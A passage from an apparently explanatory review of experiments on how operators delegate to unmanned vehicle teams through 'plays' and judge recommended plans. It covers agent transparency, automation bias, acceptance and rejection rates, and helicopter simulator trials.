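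The 900 trials are also less evidence than they seem, because they all came from the same 12 people. Repeated trials measure precisely how these people played, but not how much other people would differ. Two or three unusually good waypoint players could shift the averages considerably.

### The cost of switching strategy

Psychologists have long known that people respond more slowly just after switching to a different task than when they repeat the same one, a delay called the switch cost. Squire and colleagues also found this kind of delay when people directing several robots changed strategy.

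The delay was shorter for participants with a flexible interface than for those who had only fixed automated behaviours. Perhaps a player with both plays and direct control can leave most of the robots where they are and redirect one or two, while a player with only plays has to find another play that comes close to the new strategy.

A mission commander usually changes strategy because something has gone wrong, so the delay comes when time is shortest. Two seconds could matter to a pilot who has to pull the aircraft out of a reconnaissance play because a missile battery has switched on its radar, though they may not matter in a five-minute search. Measurements of how quickly people call plays in a steady situation would miss this delay.

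### Operators who improvised team tactics

People sometimes start to think in terms of team tactics without being given any plays. In *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007) reported four experiments with 80 participants in all and distinguished two styles of management. In the sequencing style, the operator gives one robot full attention, leaves it to work and moves on to the next. In the playbook style, a name they took from Miller, the operator gives broad orders to groups of robots.

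In one experiment, 23 people guided teams of three simulated robots to goals that appeared at random places. The researchers had already measured how a robot's progress slowed when nobody attended to it, and they used this to predict how long a team would take if the operator dealt with the robots one at a time. In the most complicated surroundings, teams with at least two robots under near-manual control finished sooner than predicted.

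The operators stopped controlling the robots in turn and spread them across the map, as in a zone defence. They then guided whichever robots were near a goal and ignored goals that were far from any robot. This supports the idea that people under pressure would rather direct a team than a series of individuals. But the operators worked out the tactic with direct controls, and they couldn't have used it if they'd had only a few fixed plays that didn't include a zone defence.

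Sequencing is particularly awkward when robots have to act together. *Mixed-initiative multirobot control in USAR*, a study of urban search and rescue robots, explains that an operator who deals with robots one at a time has to predict what each will need to do for the joint task. A mistake in the prediction or the timing can spoil the whole action. A play that already contains the timing can save the operator this work.

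Another experiment by Goodrich and colleagues shows why it matters what robots do after completing an order. Eleven people used three robots to tag three opponents, and a tag required two robots to be close to the same opponent at once. From time to time, the game Tetris took over the participant's screen, and the robots had to manage alone. In one version, the robots stopped after carrying out an order to move as a team. In another, they started a new behaviour by themselves, such as wandering in search of opponents, and at least one robot was near an opponent more often. In the valley reconnaissance, the play should likewise specify whether the aircraft circle, come back or keep watching once they have covered the valley.

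Leaving a robot to work also makes it easier to overlook a problem. In one experiment, 16 participants guided a robot through a maze while doing sums. Those who gave the robot waypoints took longer to notice that it had stopped than those who drove it by hand. An alarm and a flashing icon removed the difference.

### When no play fits

Miller's group used the term "non-optimal play environment" for a situation in which no play fits well. In work for the US Army, they studied whether people accustomed to plays would cope with it. Such people might check too little, be out of practice at direct control, or call an unsuitable play simply because it was available.

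In a 2010 experiment by Shaw and colleagues, participants supervised three simulated aircraft and could delegate at up to three levels. They then had to use direct control to handle an unexpected event that the higher levels didn't suit. Those who had the highest level of delegation as well as direct control responded fastest. They also did better on the mission as a whole, under both light and heavy workloads.

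In that experiment, having plays did not slow participants down when they had to take over. But the experiment tested only one kind of surprise, and participants had used the plays only briefly. A pilot who has called the same play every week for a year may have stronger expectations and less recent practice at steering an unmanned aircraft.

Miller, Shaw and colleagues followed this in 2011 with a paper on three experiments and a classification of the ways plays can fail to fit. In *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018) summarise the 2010 and 2011 papers and Fern and Shively's 2009 comparison of levels of automation. They report that plays improved performance and workload compared with manual control or with automation for single aircraft.

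Comparing plays with single-aircraft automation is more informative than comparing them with manual control. If plays beat only manual control, the benefit might come from any automation that flies an aircraft along a road. With single-aircraft automation, the operator still has to choose a road for each aircraft. If plays beat this too, the result suggests that giving one order to several aircraft also helps.

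### Two operators sharing a pool of aircraft

In 2018, Fern and colleagues reported a joint experiment by NASA, the US Air Force and Israeli researchers in which six pairs of friends or co-workers shared control of three or five simulated aircraft during eight-minute missions. One partner watched a building entrance in a city while the other watched a suburban road. Either partner could ask for an aircraft from the other, who decided whether to hand it over.

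Participants' most important task was to attack high-value targets, which were military vehicles that suddenly gained a gun. They also had to track other military vehicles, mark civilian ones and answer chat messages. To attack a target, they had to confirm it with a second aircraft's camera, aim a laser and fire.

Each pair used three methods of control. In manual control, they set waypoints and pointed each camera themselves. In the second method, they also had three sensor tools. One showed where every camera was pointed, another kept the camera's view covering the same area of ground, and the third pointed several cameras at one spot. In the third method, they had plays for watching a place, searching a route and preparing an attack. They could pick the aircraft for a play or leave the choice to the software.

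The attack play shortened the preparation by pointing the cameras at the target and readying the laser and the weapon. The participant still decided whether to shoot, and had to switch on the laser and fire.

| Average result | Manual control | Sensor tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-value targets attacked correctly | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Time to attack in the city | 65 seconds | 32 seconds | 33 seconds |
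| Civilian vehicles marked correctly | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |
| Time to answer a message | 28 seconds | 32 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Overall score | 62% | 48% | 66% |

The difference in overall score between plays and manual control was not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract describes performance with plays as better overall. A correct attack earned 50 points, a correctly marked civilian vehicle earned five, and an attack on the wrong vehicle lost 100. A mission with three high-value targets and seven other military vehicles was worth at most 500 points. On that scale, the difference would be about 23 points, less than half the value of one correct attack.

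Plays had clearer advantages on some tasks. Participants marked civilian vehicles more accurately with plays than with either alternative, and answered messages faster. Their accuracy in tracking military vehicles averaged 59% and didn't differ significantly between the three arrangements.

In the city, attacks took about half as long with plays as with manual control, but the sensor tools saved just as much time. On the road, neither made a significant difference. Fern and colleagues attribute the time saved in the city to software that helped participants find the target with a second camera, which was hard among tall buildings and other vehicles. A designer could provide that help without plays.

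The evidence on attention is mixed. Fern and colleagues interpret the better marking and quicker replies as signs that plays left participants with spare attention. Yet participants answered slightly over half a message fewer per mission with plays than with manual control, and did not rate their workload as significantly lower. They may have become absorbed in the camera pictures and overlooked the chat window. A pilot might similarly miss a radio call while watching a play unfold.

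The results for the sensor tools show the risk of relying on users' opinions. Participants rated the tools and the plays equally useful, at an average of 6.75 out of 7, although they scored far worse with the tools than with no help at all. In other answers, many said the tools had made their attacks worse. Each play matched one of the tasks, whereas participants had to work out when a tool would help. They had only a briefing and two practice runs with each arrangement, so the plays may have done better than the tools partly because they are quicker to learn. Trained crews might get more from the tools.

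Pairs scored higher with five aircraft than with three (62% versus 55%) and did not report significantly more workload. Fern and colleagues concluded that people might manage more than five aircraft. That is compatible with the RoboFlag result at eight robots, because two people sharing five aircraft have only two or three each.

They also warn that the benefit of plays depended on how well the three plays matched the mission. A small set of plays probably won't suit tasks that change often, and operators then need to be able to adapt a play easily.

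### When to call a play and when to steer

Together, the experiments suggest that plays help most when they match the task, and that operators need direct control when they don't. Even a play that often fails to fit can save attention. Suppose a pilot needs five seconds to call a play and 60 seconds to direct the same task by hand. If the play doesn't fit, the pilot spends another 20 seconds finding this out and then does the whole task by hand, for a total of 85 seconds. On average, calling the play first takes less of the pilot's time as long as it fits in at least about a third of cases. But if the task has to be finished within 70 seconds, a pilot who calls a play that doesn't fit will miss the deadline, while one who directs the task by hand from the start will meet it. The best choice depends on whether the pilot is short of attention over the whole mission or has a deadline for this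 one task.

The calculation also assumes that the pilot notices when a play is going badly. In RoboFlag, a poor play soon becomes obvious because the robots don't get the flag. In the valley reconnaissance, however, the pilot might not learn until later that the enemy had seen the aircraft, and so might not take direct control when it was needed.

Waypoint control may also be impractical for a pilot in combat. Laboratory participants could abandon a play and steer the robots themselves because they weren't flying anything. A busy pilot needs a quicker way to intervene, such as one command that makes the unmanned aircraft hold their positions or withdraw, and can steer them by hand later when there is time.

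### From volunteers and games to aircrew

The 12 participants in the NASA study were all men aged 19 to 25 who played video games for at least ten hours a week, and none had flown an aircraft or served in the military. Fern and colleagues chose gamers because earlier research had linked gaming with performance on this kind of task. The results don't show how pilots would perform. They might do better because they know the tactics and have trained for years, or worse if the control method conflicts with their habits.

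Sharing aircraft also creates a statistical problem. If one partner kept an aircraft too long, the other's score suffered, so the 12 scores were not independent. The analysis allowed for differences between participants but did not treat the pair as a unit, which may make its results look more certain than they are.

Many of the experiments also involve the same researchers. Parasuraman and Miller took part in most of the early experiments on their own theory, and Fern co-wrote the 2009, 2010 and 2018 papers. The findings would be more convincing if an unconnected group had repeated the main comparisons, though this overlap is common in a small field and is no reason to dismiss them. In their 2018 paper, Fern and colleagues described Playbook experiments from 2009 to 2011 as "recent".

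In 2007, Freedy and colleagues, including Parasuraman, wrote that the RoboFlag work had "partially validated" delegation interfaces for a relatively simple task, and they called for tests in tactically realistic scenarios. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) wrote that soldiers' main duties severely limit their ability to supervise even one unmanned vehicle.

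Small experiments are particularly poor at revealing rare mistakes. If none of 12 participants sends an aircraft to attack the wrong vehicle, as many as 22% of people could still make that mistake under the same conditions (at 95% confidence, assuming the 12 are a fair sample). An experiment of that size therefore can't establish that a weapons play is safe, although it can detect a large difference in average speed.

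## Laboratory experiments on accepting and rejecting recommended plans

Researchers test whether people notice a bad plan by giving each participant a series of recommendations, some of them deliberately wrong, and recording which ones the participant follows. The RoboFlag experiments could not test this. Researchers summarise the results with two measures: correct acceptance, the share of good plans that a person accepts, and correct rejection, the share of bad plans that a person rejects.

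Overall agreement with the planner cannot replace these figures. Suppose a planner recommends 80 good plans and 20 bad ones, and two commanders each accept 80 of the 100. The first accepts exactly the good ones. The second is too busy to check the plans and accepts 80 at random, about 64 good and 16 bad. Both agree with the planner 80% of the time, but the first scores 100% on both correct acceptance and correct rejection, while the second scores about 80% on correct acceptance and 20% on correct rejection.

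A low correct rejection rate doesn't prove automation bias either, because people may accept a bad plan that they would have chosen without any advice. Some researchers therefore ask for the participant's own answer first. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of people who received advice from several AI systems at once, counts how often participants kept their own correct answer when the advice was wrong. This is a stricter test of automation bias, but it suits quick identifications better than plans. A pilot won't draw up a complete plan before looking at the planner's, since the planner is meant to save that work.

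### Choosing between a preferred plan and its backup

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiment closest to a commander's review screen. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through a simplified version of IMPACT's interface. For each mission, a software agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a backup. Each participant completed 24 missions, eight at each of three levels of agent transparency. In three of every eight, Plan B was the right choice because the agent had not accounted for outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

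The participants did have that information. They received four messages before each decision, two of them relevant, according to *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department. The agent's mistakes therefore resembled the one in the helicopter mission, where the commander knows that C has a loud engine but the planner lacks that information.

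At the lowest level of transparency, participants saw only the plans. The middle level added the agent's reasoning, in text and in a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges represented factors such as speed and coverage. The highest level also showed the agent's uncertainty, using see-through wedges and icons, along with notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

Bhaskara gives the rates for the two higher levels and their gains over the lowest level. The rates for the lowest level are calculated from these figures. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the agent being right five times in eight.

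| What participants saw | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection | Agreement with the agent | Right choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 64% | 68% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 63% | 86% |

Agreement with the agent hardly changed, although participants' judgement improved a great deal. A researcher who recorded only agreement would have missed the benefit of the explanations. With the plans alone, participants were right only about six percentage points more often than someone who always accepted Plan A, who would have been right in 62.5% of missions.

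Displaying the reasoning behind a plan raised correct acceptance and correct rejection by similar amounts. Adding information about uncertainty raised correct acceptance by only two points but correct rejection by 14, perhaps because operators who read a note about fog know where to look for trouble. Even so, participants with the fullest display accepted about one in five of the bad plans.

Mercado and colleagues found that participants took no longer to decide when they had more to read, and that neither participants' own ratings nor the objective measures showed higher workload.

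Judging a recommended plan would be harder in a cockpit than in the laboratory. Participants had no aircraft to fly while they compared the plans. The explanations were always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, whereas in flight an error in the planner's map would distort both the plan and the explanation. One of the two plans was always right, so anyone who distrusted Plan A could simply choose Plan B. A commander who distrusts a plan in flight may not have a good alternative ready.

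### When more explanation stops helping

*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) reports a second experiment on the same kind of base defence task, in which participants with more transparent displays performed better and relied on the agent more appropriately. They did not report significantly higher workload, but they did take longer to respond. A few extra seconds would matter little in an eight-minute search, but could use up most of the time available for a plan to evade a missile.

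Accounts differ on what participants saw. The 2020 abstract describes one display with basic information, a second that added reasoning, and a third that also showed uncertainty. In Bhaskara's account of the team's 2016 paper, every display included reasoning, the second added predictions of how well each plan would work, and the third also showed uncertainty and the agent's assumptions. The difference affects what designers can conclude, because if every participant saw the reasoning, the predictions or the uncertainty information must have produced the improvement.

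In the 2016 results, participants correctly accepted plans most often with the display that included uncertainty, and correct rejection improved even more clearly. Yet they rated that display the least usable of the three. Bhaskara notes that the 2016 paper did not report whether the differences in acceptance and usability were statistically significant.

More information can also make people less careful. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which an agent suggested route changes for a convoy. When the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, participants accepted fewer suggestions they should have rejected than when it gave none. This benefit disappeared when the display also showed how old the fog report was. The researchers thought the extra detail made the situation ambiguous, since an hour-old report of fog may no longer be accurate. A display could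 address this by stating what the report's age implies for the route.

Participants in the convoy experiment trusted the agent least with the display that led to the fewest wrong acceptances, and rated that display less usable than the others. A designer who chose by either rating would have picked a worse display. Giving reasons also did not always help. In a second experiment, where participants had more information about their surroundings, access to the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency.

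Bhaskara concludes from five such studies that showing an agent's reasoning generally improves decisions, but that the evidence for also showing predictions or uncertainty is mixed. This supports putting the main reason for a plan on the review screen, but leaves open how much else to include. Bhaskara also notes that the studies had not yet established whether time pressure or extra work would weaken the benefit.

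### The same judgement as a suggestion, a default or a decision

The form of a recommendation can matter as much as its explanation. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, gave participants four simulated aircraft that searched for soldiers along possible routes for a supply convoy. The participants had to label each target as friendly, enemy or neutral, then choose a route free of enemies. Each of the 41 people in the analysis completed four five-minute missions, one with each of these arrangements:

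- **Manual:** the software found targets, and the participant labelled them.
- **Advice:** the software also suggested a label, which the participant had to select.
- **Consent:** the software filled in the label and waited for the participant to confirm or change it.
- **Veto:** the software filed the label itself, and the participant could change it afterwards.

This "veto" gave participants no period in which to stop the software before it acted. It corresponds to level 7 on the ten-level scale.

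In each mission, the software missed two of 26 targets. It also mislabelled two of the 24 it found, except in the manual arrangement. The researchers told participants to expect the software to be right about 90% of the time.

| Result | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correct | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload rating (out of 100) | 61 | 61 | 54 | 53 |
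| Stress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Consent and veto led to significantly better accuracy, lower workload and less stress than the other two. The comparison between advice and consent is the most useful for a review screen, because the software provided the same label with the same reliability in both. Under consent, the participant only had to confirm it. The wording also differed slightly. Under advice, the software "thinks" a target is an enemy, while under consent it has "marked" the target as one. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that "thinks" may have made participants doubt the label.

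The accuracy figures include all the targets that the software got right by itself, so they are a weak measure of how well participants checked its work. Without any human correction, the software would have labeled 22 of the 26 targets correctly, or 85%. If the scores count all 26, participants under consent or veto got about one more target right per mission. Under veto, they left the largest share of wrong labels uncorrected. A commander could likewise have an excellent record of completed plays and still be poor at catching the planner's mistakes.

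Nobody chose a wrong route with advice, although the maps were less accurate than with consent or veto. Labelling each target may have helped participants remember where the enemies were. But the difference between none and four out of 41 could easily be chance.

Rebensky and colleagues also removed six people from the analysis because their trust ratings, or the number of photographs they took by hand, were far from the average. Taking photographs by hand was the study's sign of distrust. People who accept or reject nearly every recommendation would probably show extreme trust or distrust, so the remaining group may have been more balanced than a squadron would be.

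### Giving the software a role of its own

An operator can avoid reviewing some plans by giving an autonomous teammate its own area of responsibility. In 2019, researchers used a control station for simulated unmanned vehicles defending a base to compare supervising a teammate with working in separate roles. Twenty-four people each completed four 30-minute trials, with either a human or an autonomous teammate.

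Teams with separate roles performed better on every measure, and operators reported lower workload. Teams performed about equally well with a human or an automated teammate. However, participants found the human more trustworthy and reliable, and human pairs communicated more.

These results support dividing the work before a mission, as a play does. But an operator who hands over a role also stops reviewing most of the decisions within it, and so would probably be less likely to notice a bad decision by the teammate. Better team performance doesn't show that the operator would have noticed one.

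### An assistant that recommends plays

Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, tested recommendations that were themselves plays. Ten licensed drone pilots each supervised four small aircraft that were mapping a simulated wildfire for NASA. The pilots could send aircraft back to base, land them immediately or reassign one aircraft's route to another. In each 15-minute trial, either one aircraft's battery began to drain too fast or bad weather closed in on all four.

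In half of the trials, pilots had an assistant that displayed a risk score from 0 to 100 and explained changes in the score if the pilot asked. When the score reached 50, the assistant recommended a play and selected it in the menu. In the other trials, pilots had the same plays but had to notice the problem and choose a play themselves.

| Event | Pilots who called a play without the assistant | Pilots who called a play with the assistant |
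|---|---|---|
| One battery draining too fast | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Bad weather affecting all four aircraft | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Pilots with the assistant also acted faster. In bad weather, all ten called a play, after an average of 34 seconds. Without the assistant, five acted, after an average of 67 seconds, and five never did. The 67-second average leaves out the second five, so the comparison understates the difference.

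Most pilots who failed to act on the battery problem had not noticed it, so the assistant may have helped mainly by alerting pilots to it. A warning without a recommended play might have worked almost as well. The experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the recommendation, because pilots received the risk score, the messages and the recommendation together.

Nine of the ten pilots followed the assistant's recommendation in both events, and the tenth called a play before the recommendation arrived. Acceptance of good recommendations was therefore nearly perfect, but the recommendations suited the events, so pilots had no bad ones to reject. The most worrying result is that only half of the pilots previewed the first play before executing it. If the assistant had recommended landing at a site the fire had reached, the preview would have been their chance to see the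 problem.

Dulchinos and colleagues found no significant difference in workload, trust or situation awareness, and describe the work as exploratory. Their study of ten pilots could have missed moderate differences. But the difference in the battery event, two pilots against ten, is too large to dismiss as chance.

### Time pressure, skill and task load

Two of the most recent experiments put people under time pressure, though the task was to identify aircraft rather than judge plans. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After most answers, the cadets received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their minds. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians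 of similar age and education from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022.

Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as civilians. They did so in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had been extensively tested, but in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI system or a person made no significant difference to them. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias and cautiously suggest that military education is part of the reason.

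Skill may explain much of the difference. In practice rounds without a time limit, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly. Civilians identified 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers, so they had good reason to take advice. People may therefore resist bad recommendations better when they can do the task themselves, which would be a reason to keep commanders in practice at planning missions by hand.

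Kahn and colleagues also warn about the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, or rejecting sound advice because it comes from a machine. In their account, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* rejected a correct identification by the ship's combat system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* reports that operators of unmanned vehicles who ignored the planner's prompts to consider new plans, and imposed rapid changes of their own, increased their workload and made the network of vehicles less effective.

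The second experiment, *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), compares fast advice with slower, more accurate advice. Participants look down from a virtual drone while an AI system colours the aiming mark red for a target and blue for anything else. In some blocks of trials, the colour appears at once and is right 78% of the time. In others, it is right 90% of the time but appears roughly one to one and a half seconds later, when the participant may already have decided. Planner designers have a similar choice between showing a rough plan immediately and showing a better one after a pause. A short wait might help the review if the pilot uses it to think about what the plan should look like, though a pilot who is also flying an aircraft would probably attend to something else.

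Correct acceptance and rejection rates also depend on how busy a person is. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) describes an experiment that measured how often people correctly classified objects on a simulated radar screen at different task loads. Software can use such measurements to decide which cases to refer to a person. But the researchers excluded anyone who completed less than 55% of the tasks, which left 18 of 28 participants. Because the measurements leave out the people who coped worst, a system designed around them may refer too many cases to an overloaded operator.

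Other recent work is less informative about operators' judgement. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators followed most of an agent's advice and believed they could manage 7.5 drones with it, compared with 6.8 without. *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) reports that participants in a drone search for casualties trusted their AI assistant, and that it reduced their average rating of mental demand from 2.29 to 1.43. People would probably give similar answers about an assistant that was usually right, even if they never noticed its occasional mistakes.

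### From frequent errors to rare ones

An agent that is wrong three times in eight would never enter service, but researchers make errors this common so that they have enough to measure. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, each participant received nine bad recommendations in 24 missions. If the agent had been wrong once in 100 missions, each participant would have needed 900 missions to receive as many.

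The rates measured when errors were frequent may not hold when errors are rare. Suppose a commander reviews 1,000 plans and matches the best rates from that experiment, 89% correct acceptance and 81% correct rejection.

| Planner's error rate | Bad plans rejected | Bad plans accepted | Good plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 8 | 304 | 71 | 69 |
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 2 | 109 |

With the better planner, the commander would reject about 13 good plans for every bad one. Since nearly all these rejections would be mistakes, most commanders would soon, and reasonably, become less suspicious and accept more of the bad plans too. Correct rejection can therefore fall as a planner improves, even if the commander is no lazier.

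Complacency may lower it further. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation's accuracy was constant than when it varied. The total number of accepted bad plans could still fall, because a better planner produces fewer of them. Even a commander who caught none of the ten bad plans in 1,000 would accept far fewer than the 71 in the first row. But the commander would accept almost all of the bad plans that remained.

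At an error rate of 1 in 100, a commander with these rates does better by reviewing plans than by accepting them all only if accepting a bad plan does more than about 13 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. A search plan that wastes two minutes doesn't do that much harm, but one that risks losing an aircraft easily might. This is a reason to ask for the commander's consent on a few serious decisions instead of every change of route.

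Instructors could keep commanders alert by including occasional bad plans in simulated missions, though this would work best for the kinds of error the instructors had thought of. In the transparency experiments, the agent's mistakes came from messages that participants had just read, so those who remembered them knew what to check. A commander on a real mission gets no such hint when the planner has, for example, used the wrong wind forecast.

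The planner's errors in operational use may also come in clusters. If a new missile battery is missing from the map, every route the planner draws past it will be wrong, even if its error rate over a year is 1 in 100. A commander who accepts the first of these routes will probably accept the next, because it looks the same and nothing has gone wrong yet.

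## Simulator trials with pilots and trained operators

Full-mission simulator trials are a better guide than laboratory experiments to how a commander would use a planner in service. Simulator crews judge plans between radio calls and the search for enemy vehicles, while laboratory participants judge one plan after another and have little else to do. Many of the planner's mistakes in the simulator are also ones its engineers didn't know about. However, the trials are slow and expensive, so few people take part, and most trials test many new features at once.

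### One operator, a dozen vehicles

IMPACT's operator sits at a desk and does not fly an aircraft. Draper and colleagues evaluated the complete station in simulated base defence and concluded that it supports "effective management" of a dozen vehicles by one person calling plays.

A dozen vehicles is more than the eight robots at which flexible interfaces lost their advantage in RoboFlag, but a RoboFlag player has to redirect robots as soon as the opponent moves. A vehicle with a play to watch a building needs no new order until something happens there. If each of 12 vehicles needs a decision every ten minutes, the operator must make one every 50 seconds on average. If each needs one every two minutes, the operator must make one every ten seconds and probably can't keep up.

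The conclusion also applies to the whole station, including its planning software. Operators may have coped because one play replaced several orders, or because the software saved them from comparing fuel and travel times. To find out how much the plays contributed, researchers would have to give the same planner and displays to operators who direct the vehicles one at a time. "Effective" is also a broad term, since an operator can manage a dozen vehicles effectively and still respond late to some important events.

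The developers' later lessons were mostly about the operator's work beyond the plays themselves. Frost and colleagues point out that an IMPACT operator is mainly responsible for completing jobs, and that a play is often just one way to help do that. If a guard reports someone at the fence, a play brings a camera to the spot, but the operator still has to look at the picture and answer the guard. An operator who tracked only the plays could see every vehicle doing what it should and still fail to answer the guard.

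The Task Manager is a display that tracks jobs. The 24 people who used it with a human or autonomous teammate agreed that it put jobs in a sensible order of priority (average rating 4.46 out of 5). They disagreed about whether it should also show the teammate's jobs, though all of them wanted to be able to look these up. The redesigned display shows only the operator's own and shared jobs by default, and opens further columns for teammates on request. Its developers plan to study how operators could use it to lend each other vehicles for a set period.

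### Helicopter crews in Munich

Researchers at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich put the commander in a helicopter cockpit, with a second pilot to do the flying. *Cooperation of Human and Artificial Intelligence on the Planning and Execution* (Strenzke, 2019) reports a trial with eight German Army helicopter pilots, who had 830 to 5,100 flying hours each. They formed four fixed crews and trained for two days. Each crew then flew four missions of 30 to 45 minutes, and the two pilots took turns as commander.

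In every mission, the helicopter carried troops into hostile territory while three unmanned aircraft photographed the ground ahead of it. The commander used a map to give each unmanned aircraft tasks, such as scouting a stretch of the route. The crew didn't know where the enemy's missile sites and rocket-carrying soldiers were. If an unmanned aircraft detected a vehicle, the commander had to identify it and perhaps switch to another landing site or corridor. Once the troops had landed, a new order arrived to either move a second group or rescue a crashed pilot.

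Each pilot commanded one mission with a planning assistant and one without. The assistant warned of missing tasks, suggested tasks to fill the gaps and sometimes proposed a complete new plan. Pilots could ignore its advice.

As in play calling, commanders delegated tasks instead of setting waypoints, but they assigned each task to a particular aircraft. In a play, the commander gives the team one task and the planner divides it. The assistant's complete plans were the closest equivalent to a recommended plan.

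Strenzke measured reconnaissance by how long the helicopter spent over ground that no unmanned aircraft had photographed, how far ahead of the helicopter the photographs were taken, and how old they were when it arrived. The assistant made no significant difference to any of these measures. Overall workload ratings did not differ significantly either, because the pilots used the scale so differently from one another.

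Pilots did report less time pressure with the assistant (8.3%) than without it (13.7%). But time pressure is only one of six parts of the workload questionnaire, and if the answers to the six were independent, there would be about a one-in-four chance of at least one showing a significant difference by luck. Commanders also had a significantly better idea of what each unmanned aircraft was doing and would do next when they used the assistant, though they already scored very high on this without it.

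The design makes even these differences hard to interpret. All the missions with the assistant took place in southern Germany and all those without it in northern Germany. The flying pilot had a separate assistant whose mode also changed between the two conditions, and Strenzke's text and table are inconsistent about which mode was used in which condition. One mission ran in a single direction instead of out and back, which spread the action over more of the map and lowered situation awareness. With eight pilots, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, or an easier mission could have looked like one.

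### Why the pilots' plans scored badly

The trial also compared the commanders with the planner. Whenever a commander entered a task, the software calculated one plan that included the commander's tasks and one that ignored them. Over 395 planning requests, the plans that ignored the commander's tasks arrived sooner on average and scored better by the planner's own measure.

The commanders usually sent two aircraft along the main route and one along an alternative, in case the main route turned out to be dangerous. The planner did not account for that risk and sent as many aircraft as it could along the main route, so it counted the third aircraft's trip as a waste. The result is therefore not necessarily a reason to leave the planning to the software.

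Some invented numbers show what the planner missed. Suppose three aircraft on the main route would photograph all of it, but the helicopter would spend ten minutes over unseen ground if it had to switch routes. With the commanders' arrangement, it would spend one minute over unseen ground on the main route or two on the alternative. If p is the chance of having to switch, the expected exposure in minutes is:

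- planner's arrangement: 10p
- commanders' arrangement: (1 − p) + 2p = 1 + p

The commanders' arrangement is better whenever p is greater than 1/9. When p is 30%, it cuts the expected exposure from 3 minutes to 1.3. A planner that assumes p is zero will always rank its own plan higher.

The pilots also rated the importance of different aims from 0 to 100. Scouting the main landing zone and scouting the helicopter's route both averaged 82, and scouting the alternate landing zone averaged 60. Keeping the unmanned aircraft's routes short averaged 18, one of the two lowest ratings on the list. A planner that minimises aircraft-minutes, like the one in the "Search Ahead" example, would optimise for something these pilots hardly cared about. Two of the eight pilots added keeping an aircraft in reserve to the list, and both rated it near 100.

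Engineers could build such preferences into a play by adding a setting for reserves or alternate routes. They would have to ask pilots first, and one default probably wouldn't suit everyone, because many of the ratings varied widely.

### The soldiers who walked

Early versions of the Munich planner let the troops walk all the way to their target. The plan was valid under the software's model, but it would have taken many hours and made the helicopter pointless. The engineers added a large penalty for walking to the model and barred the troops from crossing the front line on foot.

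That worked for the first order of each mission. But in two of the four missions, the second order moved troops between two places in hostile territory, so there was no front line to stop them from walking. If the planner didn't find a better solution in time, it could present a plan in which the helicopter picked nobody up. The crews could see that the plan was wrong but not why. Strenzke's team later fixed the fault by limiting how far troops could walk.

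A pilot would hardly accept this plan, so it is an easy test of whether a crew rejects a bad plan. Correcting it was harder, because the crew couldn't tell the planner what was wrong with it. The planner could in principle have accepted an instruction to take these soldiers by helicopter, but the cockpit gave the crew no way to enter one.

The same software also produced a plan that Strenzke considered intelligent. A helicopter was on the ground unloading troops when its next order arrived, and no aircraft had yet scouted the new route. The planner delayed take-off until an unmanned aircraft could reach the route and start photographing it, because the model included a high penalty for flying over unseen ground. But the model had no penalty for waiting in a landing zone in enemy territory, so a crew would have had good reason to check this plan as well.

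### Small suggestions and complete plans

Pilots preferred advice about a single task to a complete new plan. They rated both from −3 to +3.

| Statement | Advice on one task | Complete plan |
|---|---|---|
| It made sense | +1.7 | +0.3 |
| It relieved me | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| It made the work more efficient | +1.2 | 0.0 |

Only four pilots rated the complete plans, and they disagreed widely. Software faults had affected the trials with the first four participants, so some of the low ratings may reflect an unfinished prototype. Some plans contained obvious detours, which the planner would have removed with more time. A pilot can also check one suggested task at a glance, whereas a complete plan for three aircraft takes longer to read and may undo the pilot's deliberate choices.

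The planner took about 14 seconds on average to find its first plan that included the commander's tasks, and about 93 seconds to find its best. Pilots said they would wait about 35 seconds for a new plan in hostile territory, but nearly two minutes before the mission. A pilot who waits 35 seconds will therefore usually have a plan that includes the commander's tasks, though perhaps not the planner's best. An "Optimize" button let pilots request a better helicopter route. They found it useful, but would have preferred a better route in the first place.

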